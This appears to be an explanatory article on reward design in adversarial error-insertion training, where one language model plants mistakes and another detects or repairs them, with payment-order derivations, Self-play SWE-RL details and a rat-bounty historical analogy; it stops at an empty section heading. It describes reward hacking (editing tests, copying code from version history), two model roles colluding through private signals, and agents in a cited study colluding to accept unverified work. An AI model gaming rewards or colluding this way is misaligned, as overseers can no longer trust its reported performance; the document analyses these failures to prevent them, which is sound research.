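# Reward loopholes in adversarial training when the error-inserting player is paid for being caught

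## How the error-insertion game works and who is paid for what

Error-insertion training teaches a language model, the detector, to find mistakes that a second player, the inserter, makes on purpose. The inserter receives correct work, such as a solved mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests, and changes part of it to make it wrong. The detector then judges whether the changed work contains an error or, in the programming versions, repairs it. Both players learn by reinforcement learning, in which a training program gives each output a numerical reward and adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. In the usual design, the detector is rewarded for catching errors and the inserter for getting them past the detector, so each has to improve as the other does.

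In published systems, the inserter is called a sneaky generator, sneaky prover, bug injector or challenger, and the detector is called a critic, verifier, solver or fixer. Developers mostly want the detector, and use the inserter to supply it with practice material. The quality of that material depends on the rewards, and a mistake in setting them can let both players earn full reward while the detector learns nothing useful.

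### Why developers train a model to make mistakes

A detector needs examples of errors labelled to show which part is wrong, and these are scarce. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trains a critic to judge single steps of a solution, describes the difficulty for mathematics. Marking a strong model's mistakes takes expertise, and the labels become outdated because the next model makes different mistakes. A single step also has no definite reference to compare it with, unlike a final answer. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shortage of good real-world data on bugs and their fixes.

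Inserting errors avoids the shortage, because whoever alters correct work and records the change knows where the error is. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) describes a related game in which a model has to reach the right answer from a partly corrupted line of reasoning. The training needs no human labels on individual steps.

If a developer plants a large stock of errors once and keeps training on it, the errors become too easy for the detector. Choi and colleagues found that the share of the inserter's bugs that the detector could fix rose when they trained only the detector and fell when they trained only the inserter. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to inject and to repair bugs, which worked better than training it only to repair bugs left over from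 earlier rounds.

The inserter's errors seem to get subtler during training. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) follows one die-rolling problem through a training run. Early on, the inserter miscounts the odd faces. By the middle of training, it misreads the problem and doubles every face regardless of the conditions. Near the end, it takes a plain average of probabilities where the problem calls for a weighted one.

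Even an inserter that keeps learning doesn't help if it lags too far behind the detector. One round of the game raised the score of Chen and colleagues' detector from 70.8 to 76.8 percent on ProcessBench, a set of human-labelled reasoning steps. For the next round, they first drew errors from an inserter that got only 13.2 percent of its valid errors past the current detector, and the score dropped to 72.0 percent. They then matched the same inserter against the older, weaker detector, where it succeeded 32.5 percent of the time, and training on those games raised the score to 77.7 percent. They guess that the lopsided game led to overfitting.

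### History

The method comes from generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, in which one network produces artificial samples and a second tries to tell them from real data. Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, applied the idea to software in a system called BugLab. One model hides a small bug in Python code, such as a pair of swapped arguments, and another looks for it. After training, the developers keep only the second. On 2,374 real bugs, a detector trained this way located and repaired 24.2 percent, compared with 21.2 percent for one trained on randomly chosen bugs, but only 19 of the 1,000 warnings the researchers inspected in popular packages pointed to real bugs. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, had a prover argue for the answer "yes" whether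 or not it was true, while a verifier tried to answer correctly. The two players' interests conflict only when the true answer is no. Verifiers trained only with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to language models, with a small verifier and a prover that plays both helpful and sneaky roles.

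### One round, step by step

Suppose the problem is this: a jacket costs 40 dollars, the shop takes 25 percent off, and a 10 percent sales tax applies to the reduced price. What does the customer pay? The correct solution runs:

1. The discount is 10 dollars.
2. The reduced price is 30 dollars.
3. The tax is 10 percent of 30 dollars, which is 3 dollars.
4. The total is 33 dollars.

The inserter rewrites the third line as "The tax is 10 percent of 40 dollars, which is 4 dollars." The multiplication is correct, but it uses the wrong amount.

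Before the detector sees the work, a validity check decides whether the change is a valid error, meaning that it makes the work wrong by a standard independent of the detector. Here a solution that continues from the altered line ends at the wrong answer, 34 dollars, so the change passes. In code, a failing test can show that a change is a valid error. BugLab shows why the check matters. It counted rewrites as bugs even when they left the program's behaviour unchanged, and Allamanis and colleagues found that their detector proposed repairs that didn't change behaviour either.

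The detector now receives the problem, the first two lines and the altered third line, but not the original third line. Suppose it marks the altered line as incorrect because the tax applies to 30 dollars. Under the rewards that Juneja and colleagues use, the detector gets +1 and the inserter gets 0. If the detector had accepted the line, it would have gotten −1 and the inserter +1.

Training then makes the detector more likely to produce the kinds of verdicts that earned reward, and shifts the inserter from errors the detector caught towards errors it missed. Juneja and colleagues alternate between the players, updating one for five steps while the other stays frozen. Their players are separate models, as are those of Chen and colleagues. Choi and colleagues and Wei and colleagues use a single model that plays both roles under different prompts, so both kinds of update change the same weights.

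Some of the detector's examples must be correct, or it could earn full marks by answering "incorrect" every time. Juneja and colleagues take half of the detector's training examples from correct steps in reference solutions. Chen and colleagues also mix in correct steps, and BugLab always includes the unmodified code.

### The four outcomes

Each item that reaches the detector either contains a valid error or does not, and the detector either flags it or lets it pass.

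| Outcome | What the detector should earn | What the inserter should earn | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid error caught | A reward | Less than for a miss, more than for no valid error | The detector did its job. The inserter supplied a usable example, though an easy one. |
| Valid error missed | A penalty | Its highest reward | The error exposes a weakness that the detector can now train on. |
| Sound work flagged (a false alarm) | A penalty | Nothing if it never touched the work, its lowest reward if it tried to insert an error and failed | A detector that flags everything is useless. |
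| Sound work passed | A reward | The same as in the row above | The detector has to recognise correct work too. |

The inserter's reward in the last two rows should not depend on the detector's verdict. If the inserter got extra reward for false alarms, it could gain by writing correct steps that merely look odd, and the detector would be training on uninformative examples.

The key feature of the inserter's reward is how it ranks three results: a valid error that the detector misses, a valid error that it catches, and no valid error. Juneja and colleagues assign these +1, 0 and −1. Chen and colleagues assign +1 to the first and −1 to the other two. This tie is a problem when the detector is strong. If the detector catches every error, the inserter earns −1 whether or not its changes are valid errors, so its reward doesn't favour real errors over harmless rewording.

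### The game-theory terms

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to generative adversarial networks, defines it as a game in which all players' costs always add up to zero. Chen and colleagues' payments fit this description whenever a valid error reaches the detector, because one side gets +1 and the other −1. Juneja and colleagues call their game general-sum because its two rewards don't always add up to zero. They add up to 0 for a missed error and +1 for a caught one. If the inserter fails to produce an error, they add up to 0 when the detector passes the step and −2 when it flags it. The players still have opposing interests in whether an error is caught, since turning a catch into a miss gives the inserter one more point and the detector two fewer.

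Payments are shared-interest when the same outcome pays both players. Rewarding the inserter for being caught would be a case of this.

Under Juneja and colleagues' reward scheme, inserting a valid error is a dominant strategy over inserting none, meaning that it earns more whatever the detector does, because a valid error earns +1 or 0 and inserting none always earns −1. Which valid error is best to insert depends on what the detector currently misses.

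A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Suppose the inserter must put an error in one of two lines and the detector can check only one. If the detector is rewarded for catching the error and the inserter for avoiding detection, a fixed choice won't last, because if the detector always checks the first line, the inserter will soon switch to the second. The only equilibrium has both players choosing between the lines at random with equal probability, so the catch rate, the share of the detector's attempts that find the error, is one half. If both players are instead rewarded for a catch, one equilibrium is for the inserter to always put the error in the first line and the detector to always check it. The catch rate is then 100 percent, but the detector has learned only which line to check.

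So reaching an equilibrium doesn't prove that the detector has become good. Juneja and colleagues prove that their game has at least one equilibrium, but this doesn't mean that training will reach it, and they say in a footnote that they don't claim to be able to find it.

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose. A model rewarded for making tests pass could edit the tests, or copy the original code from the project's version history. Wei and colleagues block both routes by restoring the test files before scoring and deleting the history before the repair begins. A single player could use either trick alone, but in the two-line game with joint reward, the designers' purpose is defeated without either player tampering with anything.

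### Why only differences in reward matter

Chen and colleagues, Juneja and colleagues and Choi and colleagues train both roles with policy-gradient methods. The model produces several outputs, the program scores them, and the update raises the probability of outputs that did better than a baseline and lowers the probability of those that did worse. Chen and colleagues use the average reward of all samples as the baseline. Choi and colleagues use a variant called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which makes the comparison within a small group. For each programming task they sample four candidate bugs and turn the reward $R_i$ of each into an advantage:

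$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the four rewards, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The table uses an example with four sampled insertions. The detector misses one and catches two, and the fourth is not a valid error. The table applies the formula to the rewards these insertions receive under Juneja and colleagues' scheme, then repeats the calculation with two kinds of bonus.

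| | Missed | Caught | Caught | No valid error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Advantages | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Rewards with 5 added to every outcome | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Advantages | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Rewards with 10 added for any valid error | 11 | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| Advantages | +0.71 | +0.51 | +0.51 | −1.73 |

Adding 5 to every outcome's reward also raises the mean by 5, so the advantages don't change. More generally, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy gradient, at least on average over many samples, because the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one and no update can make every output more likely at once.

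Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.99 give practically the same advantages as rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Even a token bonus of 0.01 may therefore influence the model as strongly as a full point would in any group where rewards are otherwise equal.

If all four rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) notes this for groups that all pass or all fail, and it explains much of the trouble with a fixed stock of errors. The detector stops learning from an error once it catches it on every attempt, and it learns nothing from an error it never catches. It can learn from an error it catches on only some attempts. In *SWE-growth* (2026), a self-play system for programming agents, for example, a trained inserter planted a bug in the React Redux code that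 the model under training fixed in two of four attempts.

The bonus in the last rows of the table does change the training, because only some outcomes receive it. Giving ten points for any valid error is a plausible way to discourage empty changes, and it keeps the order of the rewards correct. But a caught error now gets a push of +0.51, against +0.71 for a missed one, so training mostly pushes the inserter to make errors valid and does little to make them hard to find. If only caught errors received the ten points, they would have the highest reward in the group, and training would push the inserter towards errors that the detector already catches.

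## When the inserter earns more for being caught than for evading

In the jacket problem, the correct third line takes 10 percent of 30 dollars and gets a tax of 3 dollars. Suppose the inserter has four options for that line:

- a blatant error, a tax of 300 dollars, which the detector catches 99 percent of the time;
- a moderate error, a tax of 4 dollars on 30, which it catches 60 percent of the time;
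- a subtle error, 10 percent of 40 dollars instead of 30, which it catches 10 percent of the time;
- no error at all, in which case the detector still flags the line 5 percent of the time.

These percentages are invented, and the detector stays fixed for now. Suppose the developer has reversed the inserter's payment by mistake, so that the inserter earns +1 when the detector flags its line and −1 when the detector passes it. An option that the detector flags with probability $q$ then earns $q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$ on average. The table compares this payment with two attempted fixes.

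| Option | Chance of a flag | +1 if flagged, −1 if passed | Signs reversed | Signs reversed, and −1 for no valid error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant error | 99% | **0.98** | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Moderate error | 60% | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Subtle error | 10% | −0.80 | 0.80 | **0.80** |
| No error | 5% | −0.90 | **0.90** | −1.00 |

Under the mistaken payment, blatant errors earn the inserter the most, so training moves it towards them. The detector gives the right verdict 97 percent of the time on an even mix of blatant errors and correct lines. A developer watching the two rewards would see both near their maximum, even though the detector still misses nine out of ten subtle errors. It no longer encounters subtle errors in training, and it learns little from blatant ones because it already catches nearly all of them.

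Reversing the signs removes the incentive to plant blatant errors but gives the inserter a reason to plant none. It now earns most when the detector passes its line, and the detector passes correct lines most often. Planting nothing earns 0.90, compared with 0.80 for a subtle error. The generator in *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), which writes false claims for a detector to catch, also gets its reward from the detector's predictions, so rewarding it only for evading detection could lead it to write true claims instead.

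The last column adds a validity check, which gives a reward of −1 whenever the line contains no valid error, regardless of the detector's output. With this check, the subtle error gets the highest reward by a wide margin.

### Deriving the payment order

The example follows from a short calculation. Let $M$ be the inserter's payment for a valid error that the detector misses, $C$ its payment for a valid error that the detector catches, and $N$ its payment when there is no valid error. A valid error with catch rate $q$ earns, on average,

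$$E(q) = qC + (1-q)M = M - q(M - C).$$

If the reward for a missed error, $M$, is larger than the reward for a caught one, $C$, the inserter's expected reward falls as the catch rate rises, so it does best with the error that is hardest to detect. If $C$ is larger, the expected reward rises with the catch rate, and the inserter does best with the error that is easiest to detect. If the two are equal, the inserter has no reason to prefer one valid error to another. The direction depends only on which reward is larger, so a reward of 1.01 for a caught error and 1.00 for a missed one is enough to create the loophole.

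Because $E(q)$ is a straight line, its maximum is always at one end of the range of catch rates the inserter can reach. Some programming systems avoid both ends by measuring the catch rate over several attempts and giving the highest reward to bugs that the detector fixes only some of the time.

The inserter also has to prefer a valid error to none, which requires $E(q) > N$. If a caught error pays more than no error, this holds at every catch rate. Otherwise it holds only while

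$$q < \frac{M-N}{M-C}.$$

Suppose a developer sets the inserter's reward at +1 for a miss, −1 for a catch and 0 for no valid error, reasoning that an empty change is neither good nor bad. Planting an error is then worthwhile only if the detector catches it less than half the time. The subtle error qualifies at first, because the detector catches it only 10 percent of the time. But if the detector improves until it catches that error 55 percent of the time, the expected reward falls to −0.10 and the inserter does better by planting nothing, so it stops supplying errors just as the detector becomes good at finding them.

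The inserter therefore earns the most for a valid error that the detector misses ($M$), less for one that the detector catches ($C$), and the least for no valid error ($N$), so $M > C > N$.

Rewarding the inserter more for a caught error than for no valid error does no harm if it can always make its errors valid. With +1 for a miss, 0 for a catch and −1 for no valid error, the blatant, moderate and subtle errors earn 0.01, 0.40 and 0.90 on average, so the subtle error still earns the most. When the detector catches everything, real errors still earn more than harmless rewordings, because a caught error earns 0 and a rewording earns −1.

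In practice an inserter often aims for a valid error and misses, and subtle errors are probably the easiest to get wrong in this sense, because a small change may turn out not to matter. Suppose that blatant attempts always produce a valid error, moderate attempts do so 95 percent of the time, and subtle attempts only half the time. With +1 for a miss and −1 for no valid error, the average payments depend on what a catch earns:

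| Attempt | Catch pays −1 | Catch pays 0 | Catch pays 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | −0.98 | 0.01 | **0.90** |
| Moderate | −0.24 | **0.33** | 0.84 |
| Subtle | **−0.10** | −0.05 | −0.005 |

In the last column, the inserter earns more for evading than for being caught, but it still plants blatant errors because they are the safest way to avoid the penalty for an invalid change. The payment for being caught therefore has to be well below the payment for evading, and how far below depends on how often the inserter's harder attempts fail the validity check.

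### Why any private signal can become an equilibrium

If a catch earns both players a reward, the inserter can keep its errors subtle and still get caught. Suppose percentages always appear in figures in the training set's correct solutions. The inserter plants a subtle error but writes "ten percent" in words. The detector flags every line that has a percentage in words and passes every other line.

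The detector now judges every item correctly, so it couldn't earn more by judging differently. Because it catches every error the inserter plants, the inserter couldn't earn more by writing differently either. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

The same argument applies beyond the way percentages are written, to any feature that the inserter can add at will, that the detector can see, and that correct work never contains. Examples include an unusual word, a double space, or a stray comma at the end of the line. Each such private signal gives another equilibrium in which both players get full reward. A blatant error works similarly, except that the feature that gives it away is related to the line being wrong.

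This training may make the detector worse. When another model makes an unintentional mistake about sales tax, it writes "10 percent" in figures, as usual, and the detector misses the error. The catch rate on such mistakes falls from 10 percent before training to zero. The detector also wrongly flags correct solutions that write the percentage in words.

Real features rarely separate altered lines from correct ones perfectly. If 2 percent of the correct solutions also spelled out their percentages, the detector would score 99 percent on an even mix of altered and correct lines. This is no longer an equilibrium if the detector can also check the tax, because doing so would gain it the last percentage point. But with its reward already at 99 percent of the maximum, the detector has little incentive to learn how sales tax works.

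Paying the inserter more for a miss than for a catch removes private signals, which a validity check doesn't do because the errors behind them are real. Suppose the detector looks only for spelled-out percentages. As soon as the inserter tries going back to figures, the detector misses the errors it used to catch and the inserter's payment rises from $C$ to $M$, so the inserter should stop using the signal.

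The players don't need to plan any of this. If the detector happens to flag some wording slightly more often than others, a payment for catches makes the inserter use that wording more. The wording then does predict an error, at least within the game, so the detector earns more by relying on it, which gives the inserter more reward for using it. With opposed payments, the inserter moves away from any wording the detector has learned to flag. This doesn't rule out every cue, though, and researchers have observed stylistic cues in prover-verifier games.

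### How the mistake gets in

There are several ways to accidentally reward the inserter more for being caught than for evading, even though the mistake sounds easy to avoid.

A lost minus sign is one way this can happen. In a zero-sum game, a program can compute the detector's reward once and give the inserter the negative of it. If someone drops the minus sign while reorganising the code, both players get the same reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a similar bug, though that work trained a single model and had no inserter. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text that is easy to spot. But the change also flipped the sign of the penalty that keeps a model's output close to ordinary language, so the model kept producing fluent text that was as bad as possible by the standard it was meant to meet.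 The researchers noticed only after training had finished. The same bug would probably be harder to notice in an error-insertion game. Anyone who read the 2019 model's output could see that it was awful, whereas here the visible symptom is a rising catch rate, which is what the developer was hoping for.

A developer can also set the wrong payment by basing it on how good each outcome is for the finished system, where a caught error is better than a missed one. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assigns such values for a pair of models in which a solver attempts a task and an auditor checks the result. A correct answer that the auditor leaves alone is worth 1.0, a wrong answer that it catches is worth 0.5, a correct answer that it wrongly flags is worth −0.3, and a wrong answer that it misses is worth −1.0.

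These values are sensible for whoever relies on the system, but they would work badly as rewards for an inserter. In the four-option example, planting nothing would earn 0.94, the blatant error 0.49, the moderate error −0.10 and the subtle error −0.85. The inserter would plant nothing, or, if a validity check ruled that out, it would plant blatant errors. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem. Their solver is supposed to write correct code, and they keep the table of values separate from the training rewards, which a controller chooses from eight schemes according to how the trained models behave. The separation seems to have mattered. In their comparison, a fixed reward scheme that looked reasonable left the pair with a negative score throughout training, while the controller's choices brought the score above zero. They ran each variant only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

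A developer can also create this loophole by giving both players a single team reward. If both are rewarded whenever the pair reaches the right verdict, the inserter is rewarded for being caught. The inserter controls how hard its errors are to find, so the quickest way to raise the team's score is to insert more obvious ones. The shared reward may look harmless because the developer does want right verdicts.

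*PROVE* (2026) analyzes a related case in which language-model agents can accept work without evidence that it is correct. If accepting is right with probability $p$, it earns $10p$ on average, and rejecting earns $10(1-p)$. Accepting without evidence therefore earns more when $p$ is above one half. *PROVE* concludes that the rewards cause the collusion, not a malfunction of the model. The agents gradually began colluding through their private reflections, mostly in late episodes, after enough feedback had contradicted their earlier caution.

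The natural fix is to penalize accepting work that turns out to be wrong, but *PROVE* finds this unsatisfactory. For any given penalty, accepting without evidence still earns the most reward when $p$ is above a certain value. The right penalty depends on $p$, which differs between tasks and models and shifts during training, and a very large penalty lets a few rare events dominate the reward. No player in this game inserts errors on purpose, so it isn't a direct test of the loophole. But it suggests that adding a penalty to a shared reward may not be enough, and that changing what the reward depends on is safer.

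The most tempting route to this loophole is to count an error as real only if the detector finds it, which a developer without a reliable validity check might do to stop the inserter from submitting harmless rewordings. A valid error that the detector misses then earns the same reward as no error, and only caught errors earn more. In the notation above, $M$ falls to $N$, and $C$ is larger than both. If a confirmed error earns +1 and an unconfirmed one earns −1, the rule is the same as the first one in the four-option table, where the blatant error scores highest, at 0.98. The rule discards valid errors that the current detector can't find, which are the ones the next round of training needs. The test of validity therefore has to come from outside both players.

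### When one model plays both roles

Sharing one set of weights between the two roles, as several of the programming systems do, makes it easier to code the wrong reward, though it doesn't create the loophole by itself.

Let $x$ be the altered work, $v$ the verdict, and $r_D$ the detector's reward. The same parameters $\theta$ determine how likely the model is to write $x$ and how likely it is to answer $v$. If a developer simply tells the training program to maximise the average of $r_D$, the update has two parts:

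$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r_D] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_D \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[r_D \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

The left-hand term makes the model more likely to give verdicts that earned reward, which is the purpose of the training. The right-hand term makes it more likely to write altered work that led to rewarded verdicts, which means work with errors that are easy to judge. A program includes both terms if it treats the insertion and the verdict as one transcript and rewards every word for the right verdict. To get the intended game, the developer has to replace $r_D$ in the right-hand term with the inserter's own reward, which has its own payment order.

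*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a similar problem for a model that writes and then checks its own responses. With a separate verifier, the writer can raise its expected reward only by producing more responses that the verifier already scores highly. When one model does both jobs, it can also raise its reward by scoring the responses it already writes more generously. Training rewards both changes equally, and the verifier can end up approving almost everything. In *Soft-SVeRL*, self-verification without added safeguards could make the model worse at the task.

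In an inserter game, the shared reward would favour errors that are easy to flag rather than a verifier that approves everything. Both problems have the same cause, which is that a single number doesn't show whether the checker got better or the material got easier.

*Soft-SVeRL* gives a second reason for caution: the verifier starts with the same biases as the writer, and may be most overconfident about the responses the writer produces most easily. Even perfectly set payments wouldn't fix this. If a model has wrongly learned that sales tax applies to the original price, it won't flag that mistake as a detector, and it is unlikely to plant it as a deliberate error.

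The four-option account is derived from the payments rather than from a training run that went wrong. The nearest published case seems to be what Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) call the "Empty Solution Loop" in *V1*. They trained a single model to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. The model receives 1 for a program that passes all the tests and 0 for one that fails, plus a separate reward for scoring programs accurately. They warn that if the comparisons include pairs in which both programs are wrong, the model may collapse into writing empty or trivially wrong programs, because these are easy to recognise as wrong and judging them brings a high reward. To prevent this, they train on a comparison only if at least one of the two programs is correct.

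The joint training that Singh and colleagues describe is not an inserter game, and it is not entirely clear how strong the evidence is. They say in general terms that naive versions suffer from collusion between the writing and judging roles, but they say only that the model "may collapse" into empty programs. An empty program earns nothing for the writing role, so any pull towards it would have to come from the judging reward, through the shared weights, and would have to outweigh the reward for correct programs. An inserter has no reward for correct work to offset such a pull, because its task is to produce errors.

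For the same reason, the remedy in *V1* wouldn't carry over. It works because a model that writes only empty programs never produces a correct one to pair them with, and so earns no judging reward. In error-insertion training, the correct solutions come from outside, so there is always one to pair with a blatant error, and the pair is still trivially easy to judge.

### A precedent in Hanoi, and the cobra story

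Governments have paid for catches in this way, and a historian has documented the results in at least one case. In 1902, the French colonial administration of Hanoi feared that rats in the city's new sewers would spread bubonic plague, so it offered a bounty for each rat killed and accepted the tail as proof. The historian Michael Vann, whom Franceschini interviewed in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, researched the story in colonial archives over about two decades. He says that after about three months, the authorities discovered that people were farming rats, cutting off their tails for the bounty, and letting them go to breed. A smuggling network also brought rats into Hanoi from all over the surrounding region of Tonkin.

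The people supplying the tails were like an inserter that earns more for being caught than for evading. Their income depended on how many rats the administration could count, and the simplest way to raise the count was to supply rats that were easy to catch. The numbers looked like success to the administration, which had no check that each tail meant one fewer rat in the city.

According to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, suspicion grew when people noticed tailless rats running around the city. In Vann's version on the Freakonomics podcast, a health official came across a rat farm in a village just outside the city limits. In both versions, the evidence came from seeing the rats rather than from the bounty figures.

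Vann's accounts differ in some details. The archive holds daily counts of dead rats, which peaked at 20,114 on June 12. On Freakonomics, those counts come from hired rat catchers, and the public bounty follows later. In the interview with Franceschini, the sewer workers went on strike and the high counts seem to result from the bounty. The peak is therefore not a reliable measure of how many rats people were farming. The farming appears in all three accounts, but they don't confirm it independently because they all rest on Vann's research.

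In the better-known version of this story, the British in Delhi supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred them for the money, and the breeders released their snakes when the government cancelled the scheme. Economists call such backfiring incentives the "cobra effect", after a 2001 book by the German economist Horst Siebert. Bounties on snakes did exist in British India, but The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) finds little historical evidence for the breeding story.

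The records show that many people expected cobra breeding. The British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012) describes an 1873 trial in Bangalore in which Dr Edward Nicholson paid 8 annas per cobra. Villagers brought in bags of up to 20 at a time, but far fewer after he cut the rate to 3 annas. He warned that a high enough reward would lead people to fetch cobras from distant places and keep them alive until they could sell them, but he didn't claim to have seen this happen.

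*How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Friends of Snakes Society, traces the rumour further. A newspaper repeated an allegation of breeding in 1873 but doubted it in the same sentence. In 1877, the government of Bombay argued that higher rewards would encourage breeding, but cited no case of it. Ten years later, the Bombay Natural History Society told the government that breeding snakes in captivity for the reward was "highly improbable", and suggested that the rumour came from people who collected wild eggs and kept them until they hatched. The Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation and no prosecution. It is a conservation group with an interest in the reputation of snakes, but it names its archival sources, and the British Library's account of Nicholson's warning is consistent with these findings. Vann has suggested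 renaming the cobra effect the "rat effect".

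## Bug injection and repair: paid when the bug is fixed some of the time

Self-play SWE-RL (SWE stands for software engineering) trains programming agents by having a single model insert bugs into real software repositories and then try to fix them. In its role as inserter, the model earns the most when the detector fixes the bug on a few attempts and fails on the rest. Wei and colleagues, at Meta and two American universities, released the system in December 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

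In Self-play SWE-RL, the detector catches a bug by fixing it. The detector is told that the current code fails some tests and is asked to fix it, and an attempt counts as a catch only if all the tests pass afterwards. Because the code always has a bug, the detector doesn't have to judge whether something is wrong, as it did in the jacket problem. It therefore can't raise a false alarm, but it also gets no practice at deciding whether code is sound.

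### From a repository to a repair task

The inserter starts with a repository and its installed dependencies in an isolated container. It has to work out for itself where the tests are and how to run them. Using a command line and an editor, it explores the code and then hands in five files:

- a patch that breaks the code;
- a script that runs a selection of tests;
- a list of the test files involved;
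- a small program, the parser, that turns the test output into a list of passes and failures;
- a second patch that deletes or weakens tests, so that the remaining ones no longer expose the bug.

The second patch, which weakens the tests, also serves as the description of the bug. The detector works on code with both patches applied, and its prompt contains the second patch in reverse. If the inserter makes a shop's tax function use the original price and deletes the test that expects 33 dollars, that test appears in the detector's prompt as an addition the code has to satisfy.

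Wei and colleagues also reuse the code left by failed repairs as new tasks, which they call higher-order bugs. These resemble the bugs that developers create by accident while trying to fix something else. The reuse stops after one round because further rounds would probably produce bugs that overlap with existing ones.

After 150 training steps, the 32-billion-parameter model had gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than the same model trained on human-written issues and tests. *SWE-growth* ran its own version of Self-play SWE-RL on a different model, starting from 101 source issues, and the score on SWE-bench Pro rose only from 27.7 to 29.1 percent. The size of the gain seems to depend a lot on the setup, though the smaller gain isn't a failed replication,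 because the models and training data differ.

### The inserter's reward

The detector usually makes eight attempts at each bug. Let $s$ be the share that succeed, which is the measured catch rate. The inserter's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if a validity check fails,} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1, \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The last line is the straight line $M - q(M - C)$ from the previous section, with a reward of $M = 1$ for each attempt that misses the bug and $C = -0.8$ for each attempt that fixes it. An invalid bug earns $N = -1$, so the rewards follow the order $M > C > N$. A bug that the detector fixes every time earns −0.8, which the straight line also gives at $s = 1$.

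The reward departs from the line only at $s = 0$. The line would give the inserter 1 for a bug that survives all eight attempts, but it gets −0.8 instead. Without this exception, the inserter's best choice would be a bug that no one can fix. For example, it could delete a function whose exact behaviour nobody could reconstruct from the tests. Such a bug is valid, since the code is broken, but the detector learns nothing from it.

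A valid bug of the wrong difficulty receives a reward of −0.8, which is higher than the −1 for a change that fails the checks. Wei and colleagues chose the gap so that the inserter could still learn from badly calibrated bugs.

The exception can't distinguish impossible bugs from bugs that are merely too hard for the current detector. *SWE-growth* examined 63 injected bugs with four repair attempts each. The model under training failed every attempt on 47 of them, succeeded every time on 3, and had mixed results on 13. But a second model fixed 17 of those 47 bugs at least once in four attempts, so more than a third of the bugs that looked impossible could be fixed.

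*SWE-growth* rewards its inserter for bugs that are usable in training. A bug qualifies if the model being trained always fails to fix it but a second model succeeds on at least half its attempts, in which case the successful repairs serve as demonstrations. A bug also qualifies if the model being trained fixes it only some of the time and the second model fixes it more often. The second model makes it possible to reward very hard bugs without also rewarding unfixable ones, at least when it is good at something the first model is not.

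### The best catch rate to aim for

The inserter's best catch rate is some distance above zero, and the reward determines how far. The formula $1 - 1.8s$ gives a higher reward as the catch rate falls, but a bug that the detector fixes once in a thousand tries will almost certainly survive all eight attempts, and then the inserter gets −0.8.

Let $q$ be the true chance that a single attempt fixes the bug, and let $G$ be the number of independent attempts. If the straight line applied everywhere, the average reward would be $1 - 1.8q$. With probability $(1-q)^G$, however, every attempt fails, and the inserter gets −0.8 instead of 1, a loss of 1.8. The average reward is therefore

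$$R(q) = 1 - 1.8\left[q + (1-q)^G\right].$$

This is greatest where the bracket is smallest. Setting its derivative to zero gives $G(1-q)^{G-1} = 1$, so the best catch rate is

$$q^* = 1 - G^{-1/(G-1)}.$$

For eight attempts, this comes to about 26 percent, with an average reward of about 0.37.

| Attempts per bug | Best catch rate | Average reward at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 0.05 |
| 8 | 26% | 0.37 |
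| 16 | 17% | 0.60 |
| 64 | 6% | 0.86 |

The best rate depends only on the number of attempts. Lowering the penalty from 0.8 to 0.5 would change the factor in front of the bracket from 1.8 to 1.5 but leave the bracket unchanged. A developer who wants harder bugs therefore has to run more attempts or change the shape of the reward.

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues plot the same average reward for eight attempts and put the best rate "around 0.2", below the calculated 26 percent. The difference hardly matters because the curve is flat near its top. A bug with a catch rate of 20 percent gives an average reward of 0.34, and one with 30 percent gives 0.36. They also show that a smooth reward of the form $s^a(1-s)^b$ behaves much the same way, with its peak near $a/(a+b)$.

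The detector earns +1 for each successful repair and −1 for each failed one, so it averages $2q - 1$ at catch rate $q$ and always gains from an easier bug. The inserter gains from a harder bug only while the catch rate is above 26 percent. Below that, both players gain from an easier bug, which gives the inserter a reason to avoid unfixable bugs. There is little risk of blatant errors, because the inserter stops gaining from easier bugs once the catch rate reaches 26 percent. *Hallucination Self-Play* uses a similar reward to train a detector of false claims.

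### What each validity check blocks

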